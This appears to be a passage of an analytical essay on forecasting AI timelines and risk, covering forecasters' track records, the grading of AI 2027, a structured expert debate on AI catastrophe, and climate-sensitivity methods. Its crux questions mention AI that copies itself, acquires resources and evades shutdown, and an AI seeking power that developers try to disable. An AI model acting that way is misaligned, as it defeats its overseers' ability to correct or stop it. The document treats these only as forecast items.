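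Todd's explanation for his errors is useful because it bears on a parameter that forecasters set differently, the doubling time. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the older trend and the newer one. Progress stayed on the newer trend. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, when it was more like a rise from 10% to 20%. Lifland thought his doubling time differed from Kokotajlo's because of the same wish to allow for a return to the older trend, which would have been a mistake over these 18 months.

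However, Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and the company leaders had not answered the panel's questions, so he had to judge their record from public statements. A statistical score would also reward forecasters for giving wide ranges when they were unsure. For instance, results fell within the ranges Todd gave for three of his own forecasts, including one for revenue that may turn out too high.

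### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has tested its own scenario more systematically. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many figures that could later prove wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each of the figures for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

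That average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had graphed, which contained an error.

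Combining the results also takes judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse guide. The choice has a large effect on the projected date of superintelligence. The scenario reaches it at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive at about the start of 2030, and at 84% it would arrive in July 2028.

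At the headline pace of 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, newer data had raised the pace to about 75%, and in August they estimated it at 70–90%. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match that range, without adjusting for slower growth, puts superintelligence between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

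The authors chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, but their medians were later, so they expected events to run behind the scenario more often than not. A pace below 100% therefore does not show that they expected AI too early. For this reason, Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although it was somewhat too fast overall. Most of the others he looked at were too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so anyone who prefers different weights can recalculate the pace.

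### How far a good record carries

Seven comparisons in Todd's table are closer to one or two independent pieces of evidence, because better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue together, and the two revenue figures both include Anthropic. If each result were twice as likely if the fast trend since 2024 continues as it is if progress slows, seven independent results would favour the forecaster who trusted that trend by 128 to one. If the trend alone decided all seven, they would favour that forecaster by only about two to one. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable, and adding benchmarks that rise together would not help much.

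A good record on one type of question may also be a poor guide to accuracy on another. Superforecasters, who earned their reputation in geopolitics, did worse than AI experts at predicting results on AI benchmarks. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who underestimate how quickly AI improves can still be right about how slowly the economy changes, so a single ranking of forecasters would not show which of their judgements to trust.

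Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers do not yet know how the systems' accuracy declines on more unusual ones. An example is a conditional forecast, which asks how one event would change the chance of another. Most serious timeline forecasts are conditional, since they assume that nobody slows development.

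Forecasts of acceleration depend on whom one trusts. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, which would triple the pace. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they were asked to assume AI that outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how soon they expect such AI, and short-term track records can help assess those expectations. METR has since estimated that Anthropic doubled its pace compared with 2024 and 2025, so 8% now looks low. However, METR studied one company, and the question probably concerned the whole field.

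A forecaster can also be right about a milestone but wrong about the trend used to predict it. The Redwood Research author doubted Anthropic's forecast partly because METR's trend pointed to an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. AI reached the first in April and was well past the second by November, when the best models could finish tasks that take people a working week. Powerful AI as he defined it could still fail to arrive by July 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, his 6% forecast will score well even though the trend, one of his main reasons for it, was too slow.

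Some parameters don't affect a forecast's short-term predictions. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose different doubling times in April 2026, but after a year of steady growth at those rates, Kokotajlo's predicted time horizon would be only 26% longer than Lifland's, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect reliably. Most of the gap between their dates came from the horizon each required of an Automated Coder. They could predict every benchmark score until 2028 equally well and still disagree about that requirement, because nobody can check it until a company has an AI that might qualify.

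## The Forecasting Research Institute's structured debate on AI risk

When comparing track records doesn't settle a disagreement, forecasters can try debating it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the panel that Todd joined, organised the best-documented attempt at this in the spring of 2023. The participants debated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, not when it would reach a given level of ability. The organisers recorded everyone's estimates before and after the debate, asked for their reasons, collected conditional forecasts on dozens of questions and published the anonymised data. By comparison, Habryka's dialogue of the same year involved three people and lasted three hours.

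### The 2022 tournament

The debate grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They estimated the chances of various threats to humanity, and the organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much smaller. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed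 the other's views.

The two groups often agreed about nearer events. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. (It happened in 2025.) A five-year difference between the groups on a milestone like this hardly explains an eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

Critics suspected that the disagreement had persisted because of flaws in the tournament. One participant said that discussion had tailed off, and another had noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander thought that many of the forecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. If the critics were right, more time with better-informed opponents should narrow the gap, and the institute designed its follow-up partly to test this.

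### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the debate, in which 22 people took part in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put that risk above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

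Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, and most of the remaining discussion took place on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

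| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

At the end of the debate, the least worried of the concerned participants still gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. The two groups' medians had moved five percentage points closer, but only partly because of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the discussions.

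The remaining gap does not seem to come from misunderstanding. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written for itself. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed, however, that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

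### What a crux is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the risk if it did not happen, which was possible because a consistent person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the event's probability, must average to their current forecast.

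In the researchers' example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If it does not, she has to lower her estimate to 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20. Her estimate would therefore rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, an average change of 5.6 points when weighted by probability.

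The researchers call their version of this the value of information. They measure it on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities than percentage points do:

value = P(yes) × D(28%, 20%) + P(no) × D(15.7%, 20%)

D(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log[(1 − new) / (1 − old)]

With logarithms to base 10, this is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice on the same scale. The question is therefore worth about 2% of perfect knowledge, which is comparable to the concerned group's best questions. Some questions were worth nothing. For example, in the data published as the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic called Eve gave a 3% risk of catastrophe whether or not AI played a large part in major cyberattacks.

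People can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement. The researchers therefore also calculated how much the answer to each question would reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Blake and Yael (both aliases) were a typical pair on the question of whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

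| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combine the two probabilities of a "yes" into one of about 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

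The expected gap shrinks, even by this small amount, only because Blake and Yael disagree about what the evaluators will find. If both gave a 31.5% chance of a "yes", each would expect their own forecast to stay the same on average, so the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does, and if Blake is right, Yael will probably end up less worried. For the same reason, a single question was unlikely to remove most of the disagreement. The researchers point out that if such a question existed, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

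### The best and worst questions

The table shows each group's median probability for some of the events and how much the researchers expected knowing the outcome to change the disagreement within the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
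| A robot controlled by AI assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% smaller |
| The computation needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% smaller |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 1.6% larger |
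| The US carries out at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 7.1% larger |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

These percentages cannot be added together, because many of the events would tend to happen together and the organisers did not ask about combinations.

The question about evaluators, counting its two slightly different versions together, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Most of the expected convergence comes from a "no", which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

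The answers to some questions would widen the gap because they would change only one side's views. If the five named researchers did not become less worried, the concerned participants would become more worried, while the median sceptic's view would stay the same whatever the researchers thought. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and safety researchers for the concerned group. Presumably each group expected those people to change their minds only for good reasons.

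Several familiar measures of progress had no informational value for the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether AI would write popular apps and academic review articles without help. Such questions would probably be more informative in a debate about dates, because they bear more directly on when AI will reach a milestone than on whether it will later destroy humanity.

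### How fast the world changes

The groups agreed about one long-range technical forecast. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

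The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, and thought robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to beliefs that go well beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and rarely follows anyone's theory. The concerned group started from what happened to many other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises an interview with Karger, adds that the sceptics thought the world was more resilient and that the groups disagreed about whether humanity could coordinate to regulate AI.

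The two groups also placed the burden of proof differently. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, so that all five happen about 3% of the time. If extinction requires all five, the risk is 3%, but if survival requires all five, the risk is 97%. Two people can therefore be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions. Such a difference is hard to resolve through argument, much as Cotra had predicted for disagreements over how to weigh the same considerations.

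Readers of the institute's summary argued about whether this was a difference in worldview. One suggested that the concerned group used long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harm over a longer period. The table gives the groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction, halves the human population or makes human well-being very low.

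| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up.) Part of the dispute about risk was therefore about timing. But the wider definition of harm accounts for most of the narrowing. The groups' figures for this wider set of outcomes before 2100 differ by a factor of less than five, while their final figures for existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 160. The agreement over a thousand years is also weak evidence, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over such periods.

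### Doubts about the experiment

With only eleven people on each side, a few unusual answers could change how the cruxes ranked. The researchers tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants. A few of the top questions kept their ranks, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance.

The organisers had also chosen the sceptics because their estimates were low and had stayed low through an earlier tournament. One participant objected that failing to persuade such people is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. The objection is right, although the broader group of superforecasters in the tournament had not changed their estimates much either. One of the sceptical experts added that the debate could still have exposed flaws in the sceptics' reasoning and raised their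 estimates by a few points, but it did not.

Another commenter thought the definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of what people should fear, because AI could take control of the world and leave many humans alive. The organisers had asked about one less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance and the median sceptic 1%, a smaller gap but still a very large one.

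It is also unclear how much the participants' views should have been expected to change. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the institute's participants mostly exchanged arguments about existing evidence, which gave them less reason to change their minds.

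Another weakness of the method for valuing a crux is that it relies on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. The median concerned participant thought that new US policies on AI would barely change the risk, yet three members of the group lowered their estimates within weeks because of political attention to AI. The answers could also depend on how long people thought. One question was about two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised the risk of catastrophe to 37% if both happened. When the organisers asked for about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate.

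Most of the questions run until 2030, and some may be hard to settle even then. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked what evading shutdown meant in the question about evaluators. The term might cover an AI that rents computers from several companies and restarts its copies, or only one that breaks into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem seems to settle it, though under the rules a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether it counts. In 2023 the median participants said that such a result would put their estimates at 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group, the same as the two groups' estimates at the end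 of the project. The institute could now ask the same 22 people again, but their answers would also reflect other developments in AI since 2023.

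## Climate sensitivity: how another field narrowed a disputed number

In an online argument with Lifland about the *AI 2027* timelines model, a commenter compared it to a climate model in which carbon's effect shoots up in 2028 because of something the researchers think might be happening on Jupiter. Jupiter stood for human beings, since the case for accelerating time horizons drew on how people handle long projects. The commenter also wanted the modellers to publish tests showing how much each assumption changed the result. Lifland replied that climate is better suited to quantitative modelling than AI is, but that his impression as a non-expert was that climate researchers also disagreed substantially about parameter settings.

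Other fields have narrowed disputed numbers, and the best-known example is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Scientists quoted much the same wide range for about forty years, then narrowed that range considerably in 2020.

### Forty years at 1.5 to 4.5 °C

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it loses that much more energy to space, so

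sensitivity = extra energy trapped / extra energy lost per degree of warming

If each degree of warming increases the loss by 1.3 watts, the sensitivity is about 3.1 °C. Scientists are unsure about the 1.3, mainly because of clouds. If warming thins out low clouds, they reflect less sunlight, and the planet has to warm further to restore the balance. If the true figure is 0.44 watts higher, the sensitivity is 2.3 °C, and if it is 0.44 watts lower, the sensitivity is 4.7 °C. Because the same error raises the estimate more than it lowers it, high values are harder to rule out than low ones.

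In 1979 about ten scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity for the US National Research Council. They put it near 3 °C, with a range of 1.5–4.5 °C, but did not say how likely the true value was to fall within it. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and put it back to 1.5 °C in 2013. The range was then the same as Charney's, but the IPCC gave it a probability of at least 66%.

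### Three lines of evidence and a stated likelihood for each

In 2020, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, by Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues, gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9 °C, less than half as wide as the old range.

The team first chose one definition of climate sensitivity. Earlier studies had used vague or differing definitions, which made some estimates appear to conflict when they did not. The team defined climate sensitivity by how the climate would behave in the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, scaled to a doubling.

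They then examined three lines of evidence. One was the physics of clouds, water vapour and other processes that amplify or dampen warming. Another was the warming measured since the nineteenth century. The third was the climate of the distant past, including the last ice age and some warmer periods. For each line they worked out a likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the sensitivity had a given value. They also needed a prior, the probabilities they gave to different values before looking at the evidence. The final probability of each value is proportional to a product:

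prior × likelihood of process evidence × likelihood of historical evidence × likelihood of past-climate evidence

Lines of evidence that differ a lot can still narrow the answer when combined. In Sherwood and colleagues' example, one line shows that the sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C. Together they place it between 3 and 4 °C.

Multiplying is valid only if the lines of evidence do not share errors, so the team looked for mistakes that would affect more than one. The most worrying possible error was about where the oceans warm most, which affects both the historical evidence and the physics of clouds. The 90% range from those two lines alone was 2.2–6.9 °C if their errors were independent and 2.1–7.4 °C if they shared this error.

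Sherwood and colleagues also repeated the calculation with a line of evidence removed or with a different prior. For their main prior, they assumed that all strengths of the climate's feedbacks were equally likely, which makes very high sensitivities unlikely from the start. For the alternative, they assumed that all sensitivities up to 20 °C were equally likely.

| Calculation | 66% range |
|---|---|
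| All evidence, main prior | 2.6–3.9 °C |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 °C |
| Without historical warming | 2.3–3.7 °C |
| Without cold past climates | 2.6–4.1 °C |
| Without warm past climates | 2.5–4.0 °C |
| All evidence, alternative prior | 2.8–4.5 °C |
| Without process evidence, alternative prior | 2.8–5.2 °C |

Changing the prior raises the top of the range by 0.6 °C when all the evidence is used, and by 1.1 °C when the process evidence is left out. The table shows how much more the starting assumption matters when there is less evidence.

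The team's wider range, which allows for most of these changes, was 2.3–4.5 °C. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that this was only slightly narrower than the IPCC's 2007 range. Nearly all the improvement on the 2013 range came from ruling out low values.

### What the climate panel did with it

In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5–4 °C. It drew on Sherwood and colleagues' work and added a fourth line of evidence, based on relationships between sensitivity and observable quantities across climate models. It combined the lines by judgement and rounded to the nearest half degree. Process evidence alone gave a likely range of 2.5–5.1 °C. Historical warming gave only a lower limit, 2.2 °C, and past climates gave only an upper limit, 4.5 °C.

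The panel had high confidence in the range of 2.5–4 °C. It also gave a wider "very likely" range of 2–5 °C, but had only medium confidence in the upper end. In the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses*, one reviewer praised the chapter but objected that it relied heavily on Sherwood and colleagues' assessment without really explaining the method.

Some researchers dispute the 2020 result. Lewis reworked it in 2022 and found a lower and narrower range. The reanalysis started with the same equations and inputs but replaced the priors the investigators had chosen with mathematically derived ones. Sherwood and Forest challenged Lewis's study in 2024. *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025) defends it, arguing that Lewis had found real errors in the 2020 assessment, including an invalid way of estimating likelihoods. The dispute is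 unresolved, but both sides can identify the prior and the likelihood calculation they disagree about.

Two members of the 2020 team, Marvel and Webb, describe further weaknesses in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2024). They show how much the sensitivity estimate depends on which studies count as evidence. The 2020 team estimated that the last ice age was about 5 °C colder than today, with a wide margin of error. Another 2020 study put the figure at 6.1 °C, with a narrow margin. In a simple model that uses only the ice-age evidence, the team's estimates give a 90% range of 1.2–3.7 °C for the sensitivity, and the other study's give 2.6–4.7 °C.

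Marvel and Webb also describe what they call the "Twin Peaks" problem. If two lines of evidence point to different values and barely overlap, multiplying them gives a narrow range in the small overlap, so the answer looks more certain as the evidence conflicts more. The conflict may mean that the two lines measure different things, for instance because a cold planet responds differently from a warm one. Marvel and Webb suggest comparing models that allow for this with models that do not, and giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better.

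### Running every model on the same inputs

Climate researchers also run model intercomparisons, in which many groups run the same experiments on their models. In one experiment, every group suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model. Nobody expects this to happen in reality, but because the inputs are identical, differences in the results must come from the models. Researchers have used such experiments to show that clouds account for about 70% of the variation in climate sensitivity between models.

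Knowing the cause has not made the models agree. Sherwood and colleagues report that the models' sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in one generation and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the next. The assessed range narrowed over the same period because several largely independent lines of evidence agreed and scientists understood the climate's feedbacks better. Neither Sherwood and colleagues nor the IPCC used the spread of models as a direct estimate of the sensitivity. Agreement between models would have been weak evidence anyway because, as the IPCC notes, groups often share code and may adjust or discard a model that gives an unusual result before anyone else sees it.

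### Different choices, one acceptable value

Economists have a similar dispute about the social discount rate, which sets how much less a cost or benefit counts for each year it lies in the future. The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus used long-term rates of 1.4% and 4.5%. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $12,000 at Nordhaus's, so they reached very different conclusions about how much to spend on preventing climate change.

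*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 experts on discounting, asking each for a recommended rate and for the lowest and highest rates they "would be comfortable with recommending". The recommendations ran from 0% to 10%, but 77% of the experts could accept the median rate, 2%. Only 58% could accept Stern's rate and 31% Nordhaus's. The ranges experts could accept overlapped a good deal, even though their single recommendations were far apart.

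The survey also asked for the components of a standard formula for the discount rate. The formula gave an average of about 3.5% when applied to the experts' own answers, but the average rate they recommended was 2.3%. Only 36 experts recommended the rate their components implied. Many experts said the formula left out things they considered important, such as uncertainty about economic growth. Lifland similarly adds time to his model's date to account for flaws that nobody has found yet.

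### Trying these methods on AI timelines

The AI Futures Project has estimated dates separately from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, but it mostly compared the three dates. To use Sherwood and colleagues' method, forecasters would have to choose one quantity that several kinds of evidence bear on, and state how probable each observation would be for each possible value of that quantity.

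Anthropic's labour speedup, the factor by which AI speeds up all its staff's work, would be a good candidate. The table uses invented likelihoods for three possible values, each relative to the likelihood at 1.3x. The results in every row but the last assume that the three values were equally probable to begin with.

| | 1.3x | 2.5x | 7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the staff polls | 1 | 3 | 4 |
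| Likelihood of the increase in merged code | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the faster improvement in models | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Result with all three** | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Result without merged code | 4% | 35% | 62% |
| Result starting from 60%, 35% and 5% | 4% | 90% | 6% |

In this example, someone who distrusts the code figures should favour 7x and someone who trusts them should favour 2.5x, so the two would know to argue about merged code. They would also have to check for shared errors. Staff can see how quickly their models are improving, which may influence their poll answers. If that means the polls add nothing to the evidence from the models, the probability of 7x falls from 30% to 24%. The last row shows that a different prior can have a larger effect.

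An intercomparison would be easier to arrange, because several timeline models are already public. Lifland in effect ran a small one when he put his median values into the *AI 2027* model and its successor and got dates almost five years apart. The experiments need not be realistic or produce a date. For example, modellers could all quadruple the computing power available for experiments and compare how much faster AI progress becomes. In Greenblatt's formula, it becomes about 1.6 times as fast. If another model gave a very different result, that would show a disagreement about bottlenecks that might not be apparent from the forecast dates. As with climate models, modellers would have to take into account that some models are derived from others, since METR's is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's.

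Drupp and colleagues' question about acceptable values would transfer less well. A government has to choose a discount rate, and most experts thought the choice should depend partly on ethics, so a rate that most of them can accept is useful in itself. The time horizon an Automated Coder needs is a matter of fact. Kokotajlo uses one year and Lifland uses 125. Both might accept ten years for a shared calculation, but their agreement would not make ten years more likely to be right. The question would work better for conventions, such as how to count the hours when fifty engineers work in parallel.

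### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate sensitivity stays almost the same while scientists study it, so measurements from different decades can all help narrow the estimate. AI progress depends on what people do, so its pace can change between measurements. METR's doubling time is 196 days over its whole record and 131 days since 2023. The difference may reflect a real change in how companies train models, in which case averaging the two could give a figure that doesn't describe any period.

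Climate scientists can also separate the physics from most human decisions. Using the same distribution for the sensitivity, Sherwood and colleagues projected that the late twenty-first century would be warmer than the late twentieth by a median of 1.0 °C with low emissions and 3.5 °C with very high emissions. Timeline forecasters do something similar when they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But how fast AI improves still depends on investment, which depends on how well AI is doing and what investors expect from it, so a widely believed forecast could change the date.

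The two fields also differ in access to evidence. Marvel and Webb could list 33 published estimates of how cold the last ice age was, and Lewis could rerun the 2020 calculation with its original inputs. Anthropic's redactions prevent anyone outside Anthropic and METR from doing the same for METR's assessment. METR could still publish a likelihood based on the redacted evidence, but outsiders would have to trust it and could not tell whether it shared errors with the public evidence.

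AI forecasters also have much less time than climate scientists had. The 2020 climate assessment grew out of a 2015 workshop and drew on decades of earlier research. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow more than thirty-thousandfold in five years, and the milestone might arrive before a similar assessment was finished. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues took five days to turn METR's report into a new forecast.

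## Whether the disagreement is unavoidable

Climate scientists could narrow their range because the Earth already has a climate to measure. No company yet has an AI that does all its coding, so nobody can measure what such an AI must be able to do. This difference is the starting point for an argument that informed people will go on disagreeing about AI timelines whatever methods they adopt:

1. Forecasters cannot measure some important parameters until the milestone arrives.
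2. They fill the gap with intuition.
3. Nothing has trained their intuitions about these parameters.
4. People with the same information will therefore keep choosing different values.

Lifland and his critics debated many of these points in the online discussion of the *AI 2027* model. Lifland defended his intuitive estimates by pointing out that they are common and often useful, for example in intelligence analysis and prediction markets. A critic answered that nothing like advanced AI has happened before, so forecasters have little reason to think that feedback has improved their intuitions about it. Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate the parameters precisely, and he expected much of the disagreement to last. He still thought the models were worth publishing because they offer new ways to think about the problem and show readers the reasoning behind a forecast date.

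### How far each premise holds

The required time horizon is the clearest example of a parameter that nobody can measure in advance, but a low estimate can be ruled out if AI passes it and the milestone still hasn't arrived. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder was one working year at 80% success, and the best models had reached about 3 hours. If AI covers the remaining nine or so doublings and companies still need their engineers, his requirement was too low. At four months per doubling, that test is about three years away, or less if growth speeds up. A high estimate such as Lifland's 125 years can't be tested this way until the milestone arrives.

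The disagreement may continue even after AI reaches the forecast milestone. A reader of Ord's essay for Forethought expected people to disagree for years about whether AI had passed a vague threshold, such as being able to take over from humanity.

Forecasters still have to rely on intuition when they change models. When the AI Futures Project switched from time horizons to coding uplift, it still had to guess an endpoint, though a different one. Cotra had already traced most lasting disagreements to people intuitively weighing the same considerations differently.

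*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that such intuitions come less from technical knowledge than from beliefs about history. It examines the dispute over whether AI will transform society at all. According to the paper, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. The paper also shows that some of these ideas are old. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

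Differing views of history explain the public quarrel between believers and sceptics better than they explain the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share an outlook on technology but chose requirements that differ by a factor of 125. In November 2026, METR's findings about a single company also led several forecasters to change their dates within days, which would be surprising if views of history mattered most.

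The premise about untrained intuitions is too sweeping. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that novelty is a matter of degree, and that forecasters have coped reasonably well with increasingly unusual events. The critic replied that this shows only that people can forecast some things with some precision. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, similarly argues that we cannot infer from good forecasting records in fields like geopolitics how precise a forecast about something very different should be.

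Forecasters get feedback on AI that corrects some of their intuitions but not others. Todd learned from 18 months of results that he had given too much weight to the older, slower trend. Nobody yet knows whether any guess about the time horizon an Automated Coder needs is right. The argument is therefore strong for endpoints, such as this time horizon, and weak for growth rates.

The conclusion that the disagreement will last also depends on an unstated assumption that forecasters have some reason, good or bad, for not taking each other's intuitions into account. If people know that their intuitions are untrained, they have little reason to prefer their own to anyone else's. Two people with equally unreliable thermometers, for example, would normally consider both readings.

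### Aumann's theorem

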